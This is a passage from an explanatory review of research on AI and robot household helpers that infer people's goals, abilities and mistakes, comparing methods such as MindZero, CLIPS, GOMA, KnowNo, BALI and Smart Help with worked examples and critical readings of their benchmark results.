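Here q_i is the probability the model assigned to hypothesis i, L_i is the likelihood of the observed actions under that hypothesis, and P_i is its prior probability. The second sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal and zero when one hypothesis has all the probability.

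The supper example shows what the entropy term does. After the woman had taken a second plate, the prior times the likelihood was 0.40 for supper for two and 0.05 for a meal alone. Suppose the model proposes these two goals:

| Probabilities the model gives | Reward without entropy | Reward with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 and 0.11 | −1.15 | −0.80 |
| 1 and 0 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −1.96 | −1.26 |

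The entropy term gives the correct posterior, 0.89 and 0.11, the highest reward; without it, a fully certain answer would score highest. The training algorithm samples many answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, so the model gradually learns to output something close to the posterior without doing Bayesian arithmetic.

In the household tests, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, estimated the likelihoods and priors that the reward needs. For example, it could rate putting an apple in the dishwasher as an implausible goal. Training required no human labels, and 20 simulated episodes with 968 time steps were enough. However, the small model learns partly from the larger model's estimates, so it could inherit the larger model's errors about household life.

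*AutoToM* (2025) describes a slower method, in which a language model carries out the Bayesian inference from scratch each time. The model proposes hypotheses, estimates the probabilities that link them to the person's behaviour and combines the results, so each inference takes several calls to the model. Zhang and colleagues considered this too slow for a helper that must react at every step, so they compared it with MindZero only on answering questions about people's goals and beliefs. When both methods used the small model Qwen3-4B on the household questions, AutoToM answered 54.7 per cent correctly, while MindZero answered 72.7 per cent correctly with less than a tenth of the computation. AutoToM reached 80.2 per cent with Google's Gemini-3-Flash, so it is still useful when there is time to run it.

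### Language models as helpers

Zhang and colleagues then tested their trained models and several general language models on Online Watch-And-Help. NOPA's planner chose the actions for every model, so differences in speedup should come from the goal inference.

| Source of the inferred goals | Speedup (per cent) | 100 steps become about |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2 | 102 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 2.3 | 98 |
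| GPT-5.2 | 9.4 | 91 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3 | 89 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7 | 85 |
| Qwen3-4B after MindZero training | 19.1 | 84 |

Before training, the small model was nearly useless as a helper. After training, it was slightly better than all the large models, including Qwen3-235B, which had judged its hypotheses during training. Judging whether actions fit a proposed goal is probably easier than coming up with the right goal.

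The ranking near the top is less certain because the lead over Gemini-3-Flash is about one step in a hundred, on 16 test tasks. Zhang and colleagues also turned off the large models' "thinking" modes, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, because a helper has to decide in real time. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and nobody appears to have published their scores on this challenge. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash are therefore a poor guide to what the best general models could do now.

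The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's result from 1.7 to 17.4 per cent, but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 2.3 to 4.3. The 3B model could not write its hypotheses in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on answers from the larger Llama model. They think it copied the poor quality of those answers along with the format.

They also trained versions of Qwen3-4B with one part missing. With a single hypothesis instead of ten, the speedup fell from 19.1 to 10.3 per cent. A helper with only one guess has to act on it, even at the start of a task when several goals fit equally well. Without the entropy term, the speedup fell further, to 5.2 per cent. The supper example suggests it should have been close to the single-hypothesis result, since a model trained without the term gains by putting all its weight on one guess. Perhaps the model converged on one guess early in training and stopped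 trying alternatives.

Removing the prior had a much smaller effect, reducing the speedup only to 17.0 per cent. This is surprising because, without a prior, the model can score well by including every object in the apartment in its goal. It may not have exploited this much because it was asked for varied hypotheses or trained only briefly.

### Why GPT-5.2 gave no speedup in the grid world

Zhang and colleagues ran a second test in a simpler world, a grid of 100 squares with eight coloured objects. The person wants to bring two of the objects together, so there are 28 possible goals. At each step the model outputs two candidate pairs with their probabilities, and the helper uses these to choose its move. MindZero achieved speedups of 23.0 and 24.5 per cent with two sizes of model, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash both scored 0.0.

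Zhang and colleagues explain that the large models' guesses about the person's goal kept changing. Suppose the helper stands between a red square four steps to the left and a blue one four steps to the right. If the guess changes after every step, the helper goes left, then right, then left again, and the person finishes before it has picked anything up. Each guess might be reasonable given the evidence, but the helper has to keep going in one direction long enough to reach a square.

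Some of the guesses were also inaccurate. When Zhang and colleagues asked two-choice questions about the same world, GPT-5.2 was right 50.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Gemini-3-Flash was right 68.0 per cent of the time but still gave no speedup, so it is better evidence that unstable guesses alone can stop a helper from being useful.

NOPA's particles partly protect against this, since the helper keeps a proposal until the person does something that contradicts it or the 15 steps run out. The household version of MindZero's test also carried hypotheses from one step to the next, which may be why GPT-5.2 was somewhat useful there.

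The grid-world comparison was also uneven. The trained model's prompt included a hint that the person always goes to the nearer of her two objects first, and the untrained models' prompts did not. This hint helps a lot in deciding which object to fetch, so it may explain part of MindZero's lead in the grid world, and the household results are the fairer test.

### Twelve people and four tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the trained model could help real people by having 12 students at Johns Hopkins University take the place of the simulated person in four of the household tasks. The average speedup was 2.6 per cent with the untrained Qwen3-4B, 19.7 per cent with the version trained with MindZero and 23.4 per cent with Gemini-3-Flash.

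| Task | Alone | Untrained Qwen3-4B | MindZero | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| 5 | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| 8 | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| 13 | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |

The average step counts in the table show differences between tasks that the 2.6 per cent figure does not. The untrained model saved people 14 steps on one task but added 11 on another. MindZero saved steps on all four tasks, which is stronger evidence for it than the average.

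Gemini-3-Flash did slightly better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small model that could run in the home performs comparably to a large commercial one. They may be right, but four tasks are too few to show it, and the standard errors (over six percentage points) are larger than the difference between the two models.

Acting in a simulated apartment also differs from living in a real one. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (NeurIPS 2025) tests goal inference on recordings of real people. Its roughly 30 hours of data from 363 participants include images, sound, digital information and the wearer's earlier behaviour. When the wearer's goal was one of several listed options, people chose it 93 per cent of the time and the best vision-language model about 84 per cent.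 A household helper has a harder job because it must come up with the right option itself, early enough to be useful.

### Comparing the two sets of speedups

Puig and colleagues report a speedup of 1.29, while MindZero reports 19.1%, or 0.191 on the same scale. The 1.29 comes from a helper that knew the goal, and nobody ran such a helper under MindZero's conditions. So the ratio of the two figures, about one seventh, doesn't show how much of the possible speedup MindZero achieves.

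Those conditions differed in several ways. MindZero's test had 16 tasks from four activities, while NOPA's had 100 from five. NOPA's helper had to learn the range of possible goals from its training episodes, but the prompt for the language models lists five kinds of task, 11 kinds of object and five destinations. The models are also told that the person will stick to one task and put everything in the same place. Both papers describe testing in apartments that the helper had not seen in training, but the list in Zhang and colleagues' appendix has one apartment in both the training and test groups.

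The two papers also give different accounts of what the helper can see. In NOPA's version, it sees everything. Zhang and colleagues call the household only partially observable, but one of their published prompts lists the contents of the fridge and kitchen cabinets before the person has taken a step, so it is unclear how much less their helper could see, if at all.

Zhang and colleagues did not run the original NOPA either, so it is unclear whether its trained network infers goals better or worse than their language model. The comparison would be easy to make and quite informative, because NOPA's network had 6,000 labelled episodes to learn from and the language model had 20 unlabelled ones.

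### Habits, and whether help is needed

NOPA and MindZero both start each task knowing nothing about the person they are helping. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) criticises online goal inference in general for this. Such methods take the set of goals and the way people act on them as given, and they cannot learn that someone always has coffee at eight. For that person, the time of day is better evidence than the first 10 steps of any task, and a helper that used it could have the cup ready before she reached the kitchen.

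The alternative is to learn a person's routine and predict her next action without inferring her goal. *Robots That Take Initiative* points out that this approach has a weakness too, because a list of past actions doesn't include their purpose. If she runs out of coffee and makes tea, a helper that relies only on her routine may still bring the coffee cup and filter, while one that has inferred that she wants a hot drink can bring a teapot.

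*An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) proposes learning a person's habits while keeping some of the structure of the activity. The robot stores each activity as a series of phases and records the help the person tends to want in each. After every day, it updates this memory using its observations and the person's feedback. It can then help differently in different homes, even when the scenes look the same. For example, if a woman always uses a second plate to cover a dish, a robot that had learned this would not bring out forks when she takes one out.

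Measuring speedup also rewards a helper for doing as much as it can, although people may prefer to do some things themselves. The helper in *MindHelper* (2026) infers what the person wants and whether she is mistaken about something, such as where an object is, but it acts only when the unstated goal or the false belief is hindering her. If she wrongly believes that the glasses are in the left-hand cupboard and is busy with the forks, it says nothing. This saves fewer steps than NOPA would, but the helper interrupts less and has fewer chances to be wrong.

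The fixed list of goals remains the hardest limit to remove. NOPA cannot propose a goal outside its 136 types of condition, and MindZero's prompt restricts the language model to the listed objects and destinations. A language model could in principle describe any goal that fits into a sentence, and *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses this ability. Its robot keeps a posterior over goals that nobody has listed in advance, updates it from what the person does and says, and asks a question when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption.

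## CLIPS and its successors: combining what people say with what they do

People often ask for help, but they rarely spell out what they need. "Can you pass me the plates?" doesn't specify how many plates the speaker wants, or what for. If she has just put three glasses on the table, three dinner plates are a good guess. If she is standing at an open dishwasher, she probably wants the dirty ones. The helpers in Watch-And-Help, NOPA and MindZero only watched the person, so they could not have used her request. A helper that only follows instructions would hear the request but would not use the glasses or the dishwasher to work out what she meant.

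In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), a helper that infers people's goals from both what they say and what they do.

### From a request back to a goal

CLIPS starts from a model of how people make requests. A person has a goal and plans steps for both herself and the helper to reach it. She follows her own part of this joint plan, with the occasional lapses that the Boltzmann model allows. At any point she may also look some way ahead in the plan, pick out a few actions worth mentioning, and put them into words, as in "I'm getting the blue key, can you open the green door?" She leaves out the rest because long instructions take effort.

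To infer the goal, the helper runs this model backwards. It computes a joint plan for each possible goal and lists the short commands that the person might draw from that plan. A language model then scores how likely each command is to come out as the words she used. The helper combines these scores into a likelihood for her words and multiplies it by the likelihood of her actions:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

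The language model therefore only assesses whether a sentence is a natural way to express a given command, and the planner infers the goal.

In the example with the glasses, suppose the woman could have three goals, each with a prior of one third. The table's second and third columns give made-up likelihoods of her putting out three glasses and of her asking for "the plates". The other columns give the resulting posteriors.

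| Goal | Likelihood of three glasses | Likelihood of "the plates" | Posterior from glasses | Posterior from words | Posterior from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supper for three | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Drinks for three | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Supper for two | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

The glasses show that there are three people but not whether they will eat. The request shows that somebody will eat, but it could mean supper for two or for three. Either clue alone leaves two goals equally likely, but together they make supper for three about twelve times as likely as supper for two.

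CLIPS leaves the helper's own actions out of the evidence. The joint plan includes steps for the helper, so if its past actions counted, a helper that had stood still would infer from its own inaction that the plan gives it nothing to do. It would then conclude that the person needs no help and continue to stand still.

CLIPS chooses actions using the same posterior-weighted shortcut as Fern and colleagues, so knowing the exact goal often matters less. If a surplus plate means 2 extra steps for the woman and a missing one means 10, the helper should bring three plates whenever supper for three is more than a fifth as likely as supper for two.

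### Testing CLIPS with gems and dinner tables

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the doors-and-keys game, where the person wants one of four gems, and on 25 household problems in VirtualHome, with 6 to 12 possible goals. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the helper has to infer that she wants three of each. In one game problem, she asks for a single red key but needs two to reach her gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

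The comparison included versions of CLIPS that used only the person's words or only their actions, and a literal helper that satisfied the request in the quickest way without considering the person's goal. Plan lengths in the table are relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means reaching the goal took 26 per cent longer.

| Method | Probability given to true goal, game | Plan length, game | Probability given to true goal, household | Plan length, household |
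|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal helper | none | 1.55 | none | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human raters | 0.67 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

With four gems in the game, a random guess would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, and the actions alone did little better. Adding the actions to the words raised the probability from 0.55, with words alone, to 0.74. CLIPS could not have reached 1, because some problems did not contain enough evidence to distinguish the goals. In the household problems, it chose all the help the person needed, but on average about 13 per cent of the help it chose was unnecessary.

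The raters were 100 people in the United States who each judged 15 of the game problems, marking the gems that the person might be after and saying how the robot should help. CLIPS's correlation with the average rating was 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for the median rater. This comparison favors CLIPS because the raters could only tick a gem or leave it blank, while CLIPS gave finely graded probabilities, which are bound to track an average more closely.

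The comparison with GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has replaced the model several times since 2024. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the rules the raters had read and the last frame of the animation they had watched. It inferred the goal barely better than chance, and its choices of help correlated at only 0.11 with the raters' choices. The researchers suggest that it struggled with spatial reasoning and planning.

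The comparisons with the stripped-down versions of CLIPS remain more informative, because they show what each kind of evidence contributes to the same method. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the problems themselves and varied how much the words and the actions revealed, so the size of the gaps depends partly on their choices. The simulated person also followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. The helper stopped updating its posterior once she had spoken, which matched what the raters knew but meant that it could not learn from her reaction to its help.

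CLIPS also computes a plan for every possible goal, which would be slow for the 661 goals of Online Watch-And-Help. And it cannot ask questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people ask when they are confused, and that a helper would need to plan ahead using its own possible future beliefs to see the value of asking.

### Messages that change a plan

*GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) presents a helper in VirtualHome that decides when to tell a person something useful, such as where it has seen the plate they are searching the cupboards for. It infers the person's goal from actions and words together, much as CLIPS does. Because neither the helper nor the person can see the whole apartment, it also estimates what the person knows.

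For each fact it could share, the helper predicts what the person would do next with and without that fact. The value of the message is the difference between the two predictions, minus a fixed cost for speaking:

value of sharing a fact = KL(her plan if told, her plan if not told) − cost

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the plates are on the coffee table. If the helper says nothing, the woman will look in the fridge with probability 0.5, in the cabinet with 0.45 and on the coffee table with 0.05. If it tells her where they are, the probabilities become 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The divergence is about 2.4, which exceeds a penalty for speaking of 0.5, so the helper tells her. If she was already going to look on the coffee table with probability 0.85, the divergence is only about 0.02 and the helper stays quiet. The helper values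 its questions in the same way, by how much the answers would change its own plan.

Ying and colleagues call this value a proxy because it measures how much a message would change the plan, not how many steps the change would save. A fact that switched her from one good route to an equally good one would score well without helping her.

Ying and colleagues ran 25 simulated household scenarios, three times each. GOMA finished in 20.1 steps on average, a speedup of 0.56. They also tested a helper that shared random facts about objects, and CoELA, an earlier helper that uses a language model. CoELA told the person about objects it had found for its own part of the job, but not about objects she was looking for. In a two-room cooking game, they scored helpers by adding up the steps taken, the penalties for cold food and a penalty for each message, so lower scores were better. A helper that reported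 every finished job and regularly asked about the person's progress scored 72, compared with 65 for a silent helper and 58 for GOMA.

Twelve people then replaced the simulated person in the household tasks, for 60 trials in all, and GOMA again gave the largest speedup. In simulation, the helper that shared random facts had done slightly better than a silent one because it occasionally mentioned something useful. With real people it did no better than the silent one, because they stopped paying attention to it. The simulated person never stops paying attention, so such simulations will tend to make talkative helpers look better than they are.

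The participants also thought that only GOMA understood their goal, although CoELA inferred goals by the same method. They could judge a helper's understanding only from what it said and did.

### KnowNo: when to ask about an instruction

In GOMA, the designer has to pick the penalty for speaking. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, instead start from how often the robot should succeed and use that to work out when it has to ask. Their method, KnowNo, is for robots that use a language model to turn an instruction into a next step.

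In KnowNo's example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model proposes four possible steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". KnowNo then asks the model a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and uses the probability the model gives each option's letter as its confidence in that option. These confidences may be badly off, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns them into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

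The method needs N practice scenarios for which somebody has marked the correct option. It sorts the confidences that the model gave to the correct options from highest to lowest. For a success rate of 1 − ε, the threshold is the confidence at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches the threshold. It acts if exactly one option is left and asks otherwise.

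Suppose the correct options in nine practice scenarios received confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.78, 0.70, 0.59, 0.38 and 0.15. For a success rate of 80 per cent, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.38. For 90 per cent, it is the ninth value, 0.15.

| Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Target 80 per cent | Target 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.41 | ask | ask |
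| 0.72 | 0.17 | use the plastic bowl | ask |

A higher target success rate lowers the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. The guarantee holds however poor the model's confidences are, because a model that is often wrong produces a low threshold, which makes the robot ask more questions. Ren and colleagues used 400 practice scenarios and a stricter version of the calculation, and report that KnowNo reached its target success rates with 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the methods they compared it with.

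The guarantee holds only if new requests come from the same mix of situations as the practice scenarios and the person answers the question correctly. These conditions could easily fail in a home. The guarantee also applies only to the average over that mix. If microwave requests are rare, a robot could fail on most of them and still meet a 90 per cent target by getting nearly every request about cutlery right.

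KnowNo also uses only the instruction and the scene in front of the robot, with no model of the person's plan. If the woman had just taken the plastic bowl of soup out of the fridge, CLIPS's approach could work out which bowl she meant without asking her.

### Goals that nobody listed

KnowNo includes a fifth option because the right answer may be missing from the list. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops the fixed list. It defines an Open-Universe Assistance Game, in which the person has a set of goals expressed in ordinary language, and the set can change during the conversation. For example, someone who wants ingredients for a cake may decide on vanilla for 12 people and then remember that one guest can't eat dairy. The helper's reward is the number of current goals it satisfies.

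Nobody can solve such a game exactly, so Ma and colleagues approximate it with GOOD (goals from open-ended dialogue). After each exchange, a language model proposes sets of goals that would fit the conversation, and GOOD removes those that have become unlikely. To rank the rest, GOOD uses the model to compare two sets at a time and pick the more likely one. A clear winner gets two points, and the loser gets two points against it. GOOD turns the points into an estimated win rate and acts on a set when the estimate is at least 0.85 and its variance is small enough. Each set starts with one point for it and one against, so three clear wins and no losses are enough, as they raise the estimate to 7/8, or 0.875.

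Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates included the correct answer, pairwise comparison picked it every time, while asking the model directly for the most likely candidate worked 59 to 63 per cent of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise accuracy fell to 33 per cent, no better than the alternatives. As with MindZero, recognising the right goal seems easier than generating it.

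They also tried GOOD on shopping, programming and a simulated household robot. One simulated user of the robot wanted a tidy desk, while another worked best with a bit of mess. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat helpers without explicit goals, as judged by a language model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because GOOD had seven configurations and so had seven chances to do well. GOOD learns only from conversation, so it would not take the woman's three glasses into account.

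*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Ghose and colleagues, presents BALI, a system that uses a person's actions as well as her words to infer her goal. A person says something vague, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and begins to cook. After each of her actions, a language model revises a list of dishes she might be making. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and picks an action that suits the likely dishes and her stated preferences.

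BALI measures its uncertainty as a fraction of the maximum possible for the number of candidate dishes. With two dishes at probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11, the fraction is 0.5. BALI asks a question when this fraction exceeds its current threshold for interrupting. The threshold is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot doesn't ask twice in a row unless it is very unsure. It picks the question whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most. For example, "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the candidates are porridge and a parfait.

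Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions with 30 recipes that the robot did not know in advance. The recipes took 23 steps on average. Accuracy in the table is the share of steps at which the robot's best guess was the right dish.

| Method | Unnecessary steps per session | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 13.4 | 56.7 |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8 |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 57.5 |
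| BALI with questions | 4.1 | 75.2 |
| BALI with questions and a larger model | 3.1 | 78.9 |

Without asking questions, BALI guessed the dish correctly about as often as GOOD but made far fewer mistakes. The right dish was among BALI's top three guesses 98 per cent of the time, and a robot can do plenty of useful work that suits all three. GOOD was also at a disadvantage because Ghose and colleagues had to add a step to turn its best guess into a cooking action. Asking about two questions per session raised BALI's accuracy by nearly 18 percentage points but prevented less than one mistake per session. Guessing the goal more accurately evidently doesn't always prevent many mistakes, and most of the improvement in helping came from combining words, actions and planning.

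One reported result doesn't fit the others. With questions, the robot's last wrong guess reportedly comes 6 to 7 per cent of the way through a session, which would imply an accuracy of over 90 per cent. The counts of unnecessary steps are safer to rely on.

Open-ended goals can still lead to mistakes. When Ghose and colleagues gave the robot the 30 recipes and many ways of making each, it made 0.12 mistakes per session without questions and none with them. Their three trials with a real robot arm were only a demonstration. The participants came from the same research group and said aloud what they were doing, so the robot did not have to recognise their actions. The robot also took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step, long enough for many cooks to fetch the ingredient themselves.

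### How many questions are worth asking

A robot that lives with someone can spread its questions over many days. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with ten artificial people in five homes. Every hour from nine in the morning, the robot decides whether to help immediately or first ask about either the person's overall goal or the specific task she needs done. It stores what it learns for later days.

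He and colleagues score each robot by what they call clarification utility:

utility = share of correct help / (1 + questions per decision)

This formula penalizes questions heavily. A robot that is right 60 per cent of the time and never asks scores 0.60. If it asks at every second decision and is right 80 per cent of the time, it scores only 0.53. A robot that asks every time cannot score above 0.5, even if it never makes a mistake. That penalty may be reasonable when a robot is fetching a book, but few people would want it to guess which medicine to bring them because asking would lower its score.

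Robots that could ask questions generally did better than robots that could not, especially in the harder tasks, where they saw only the start of an activity and had no description of it. But the robots that asked the most did not have the highest utility. A model prompted with a few examples asked more than any other and was often right about the immediate job, but it was weaker at inferring the person's overall purpose. Policies that learned when to ask gave nearly as much help with fewer questions. He and colleagues found that these policies tended to ask when the situation was uncertain and to rely on information from past days once it became useful. The simulated people never got annoyed at being asked, but the responses of GOMA's participants suggest that real people would.

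A robot can just as easily ask too little. Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, trained a robot to search a home and to ask about vague requests such as "bring me some snacks". In simulation it completed 56.9 per cent of 65 ambiguous tasks, two more tasks than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (53.8 per cent). The robot's improvement from 36.9 per cent, after a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded useful questions, is better evidence that robots can learn to ask.

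On a physical robot, the trained model completed 78.3 per cent of 60 tasks but only 55 per cent of the ambiguous ones. It asked an average of 0.55 questions per ambiguous task, fewer than in either kind of task with clear instructions. So it asked nothing in at least 45 per cent of the tasks that Mi and colleagues had deliberately made ambiguous. The averages don't show whether those were the tasks it failed.

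These methods mostly leave out how bad a mistake would be, even though that largely determined when to ask in the supper example. GOMA compares plans, BALI measures uncertainty, and KnowNo and PACT count all mistakes equally, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting it on the wrong shelf.

KnowNo would be the easiest to repair. A designer could calibrate it separately for actions that cannot be undone and give those a stricter target. The robot would then ask more questions, and the calibration would need more practice data. For a success rate of 99.6 per cent, the position formula requires at least 249 practice scenarios involving such actions. With fewer, no threshold is low enough to give the guarantee, so the robot has to ask every time.

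## Smart Help, CHAIC and HelpMeOut: recognising what a person cannot do or has got wrong

A helper that has inferred the right goal still has to decide how much of the work to leave to the person. Suppose the woman laying the table can do everything except reach the glasses on the top shelf. Passing her the glasses solves her problem. Laying the whole table for her would be faster, but she may have wanted to do it herself. She may also have made a mistake, such as putting out forks for soup, in which case a helper that fetches another fork makes it worse.

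### Inferring goals and abilities together

In Watch-And-Help and NOPA, the simulated person had the same abilities as the helper. In *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, CVPR 2024), the person's abilities may differ from the helper's, so the helper has to infer what she can do as well as what she wants.

The two inferences depend on each other. Suppose the woman is equally likely to want a glass from the top shelf or a mug from the counter, and she takes the mug. Suppose also that she would do this with probability 0.9 if she wanted the mug, and 0.05 if she wanted the glass and could reach it. A helper that assumes she can reach the shelf puts the probability that she wants the glass at 0.05. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that she can't reach it, and that if she wanted the glass but couldn't reach it, she would take the mug with probability 0.8. The probability that she wants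 the glass rises to 0.23, perhaps enough to justify offering it to her.

The simulated people in Smart Help cook a potato, put food away or make coffee. Six numbers describe a person's abilities: how high she can reach, how much she can lift, and how well she can open, close, switch on and switch off objects. Each person has at most one limitation. The helper doesn't know the six numbers or the goal, but it can tell whether an action it observes has succeeded. A neural network estimates goal and ability together from the last five moments, and a second network uses its output to choose an action. After training on 60,024 recorded sequences, the first network predicted the goal correctly 83.6 per cent of the time.

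During training, the helper gains 20 points for completing one of the person's goals (here, a single stage such as opening the microwave) but loses 30 if she could have completed it herself. If p is the probability that she can't, stepping in earns an average of 20p − 10(1 − p) points. Ignoring smaller penalties for wasted steps and a 20-point penalty for an unfinished task, the helper should step in when p is above one third.

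The timing of the penalty also matters. A helper trained with it from the start finished only 18 per cent of the test tasks, probably because it learned to avoid helping before it had learned how to help. The final version trained first without the penalty, then more briefly with it.

### Measuring whether help was needed

Cao and colleagues added two measures to the usual success rate. Helping necessity is the share of the helper's completed goals that the person could not have managed alone. Helping rate is how often the helper helped when the person needed it.

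| Helper | Tasks finished | Helping necessity | Helping rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| First training round only, no ability estimate | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| First training round only | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Both rounds, no penalty for unneeded help | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Both rounds, with the penalty | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Planner that knew the true goal | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

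The penalty made help better targeted without reducing success much. In one run, the person couldn't open the microwave. The helper trained without the penalty opened it and later also switched it off, while the helper trained with the penalty only opened the door. Even the better helper left more than half of the tasks unfinished.

The evidence has two problems. The published formula counts a failed task as zero necessity, so necessity could never exceed the success rate, yet it does in several rows. Cao and colleagues must have calculated the reported scores some other way. They also left out the seven combinations of task and ability in which the person could finish alone, so the test doesn't measure whether the helper would avoid interfering with a fully capable person.

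### Physical limits seen through a camera

*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) made the observation problem harder. In its challenge, CHAIC, the helper gets its own position, a list of what it is holding, and colour and depth images from its own camera. It has to follow the person around to find out what she is doing and whether she is succeeding.

CHAIC has four kinds of constrained person: a child 1.2 metres tall, a wheelchair user, a frail person with a sixth of normal strength, and someone who is walking a bicycle and looking after a child. In each task, the person wants to move a set of objects to one place before time runs out. Actions beyond the person's limits sometimes succeed, but the further an object is out of reach, the less likely the person is to get it. A single success or failure therefore isn't enough to establish what the person can do.

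The strongest general helper used one network to recognise objects, another to recognise the person's actions, and GPT-4 to choose what to do next. The first three columns of figures below give the percentage of the objects the person wanted that reached their destination. The last column gives the percentage of the objects the GPT-4 helper itself delivered that the person wanted.

| Task | Person alone | With GPT-4 helper | With helper that knew the goal | GPT-4 deliveries that were wanted |
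|---|---|---|---|---|
| No physical limits | 53 | 65 | 77 | 25 |
| Objects on the floor, wheelchair user | 51 | 70 | 82 | 43 |
| Obstacles between rooms, wheelchair user | 7 | 42 | 60 | 47 |
| Objects high up, child | 30 | 38 | 49 | 29 |
| Containers high up, child | 37 | 49 | 69 | 30 |
| Destination high up, child | 28 | 36 | 61 | 35 |
| Shopping with a bicycle | 37 | 58 | 61 | 74 |
| Moving furniture, frail person | 17 | 69 | 76 | not reported |

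The GPT-4 helper improved results on every task, but in all the indoor ones most of what it delivered was unwanted. The main score doesn't count unwanted deliveries, although in a real home somebody would have to put them back. The action-recognition network was right 86 per cent of the time on prepared clips, so Du and colleagues suspect that furniture and distance often hid the person's actions during the tasks. They also think GPT-4 was poor at dividing its time between watching the person and doing the work. The helper that knew the goal could also identify every object perfectly, so the gap between it and the GPT-4 helper isn't all due to goal inference.

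When Du and colleagues ran Smart Help's method in CHAIC, the person and assistant together delivered fewer objects than the person alone in five of the eight tasks. This is weak evidence about whether inferring ability is useful, because learning from images takes a lot of training and the simulator took a day to produce 10,000 training steps. But it suggests that Smart Help's results depended heavily on clean descriptions of the scene. The language-model results date from mid-2024, and OpenAI has since replaced those models.

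### Errors in a familiar task

A person may also be physically able to do every step and still make mistakes. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes someone with a cognitive impairment who makes instant coffee, forgets to stir it and then picks up a fork to add sugar. She knows what she wants and isn't asking for help. Inverse planning is poorly suited to this case because it treats odd actions as noise or as evidence for a different goal.

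HelpMeOut tests whether a system can detect such errors while a task is under way. The system is given the name of the task and receives the person's actions one at a time. After each action, it estimates the probability that an error has just occurred and which kinds of error have occurred so far. The nine kinds come from clinical tests in which patients do everyday tasks such as making toast or wrapping a present.

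Wang and colleagues generated 20,000 episodes from 50 household tasks, 12,000 of them with errors. Their generator follows a theory from neuropsychology in which people omit steps when a goal fades from mind and make other errors when they fail to suppress a competing action. Each stage of a task has an activation level, which starts at 0.48 on average and falls by a fifth from one stage to the next. The simulated person skips any stage with a level below 0.30. Skipping becomes more likely as the task goes on, because the average level falls to 0.31 at the third stage and 0.25 at the fourth. Wang and colleagues matched the overall mix of errors to that of patients with stroke, brain injury or dementia.

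The best of the trained monitors reads a graph of the scene along with each action. The table shows how often its first alarm came at exactly the step where the error became visible.

| Error | Example | Alarm at the right step (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | never stirring the coffee | 58 |
| Sequence | buttering bread before toasting it | 74 |
| Anticipation | closing a gift box's lid before its flaps | 29 |
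| Perseveration | adding sugar again after buttering the toast | 42 |
| Object substitution | using jam in place of butter | 0 |
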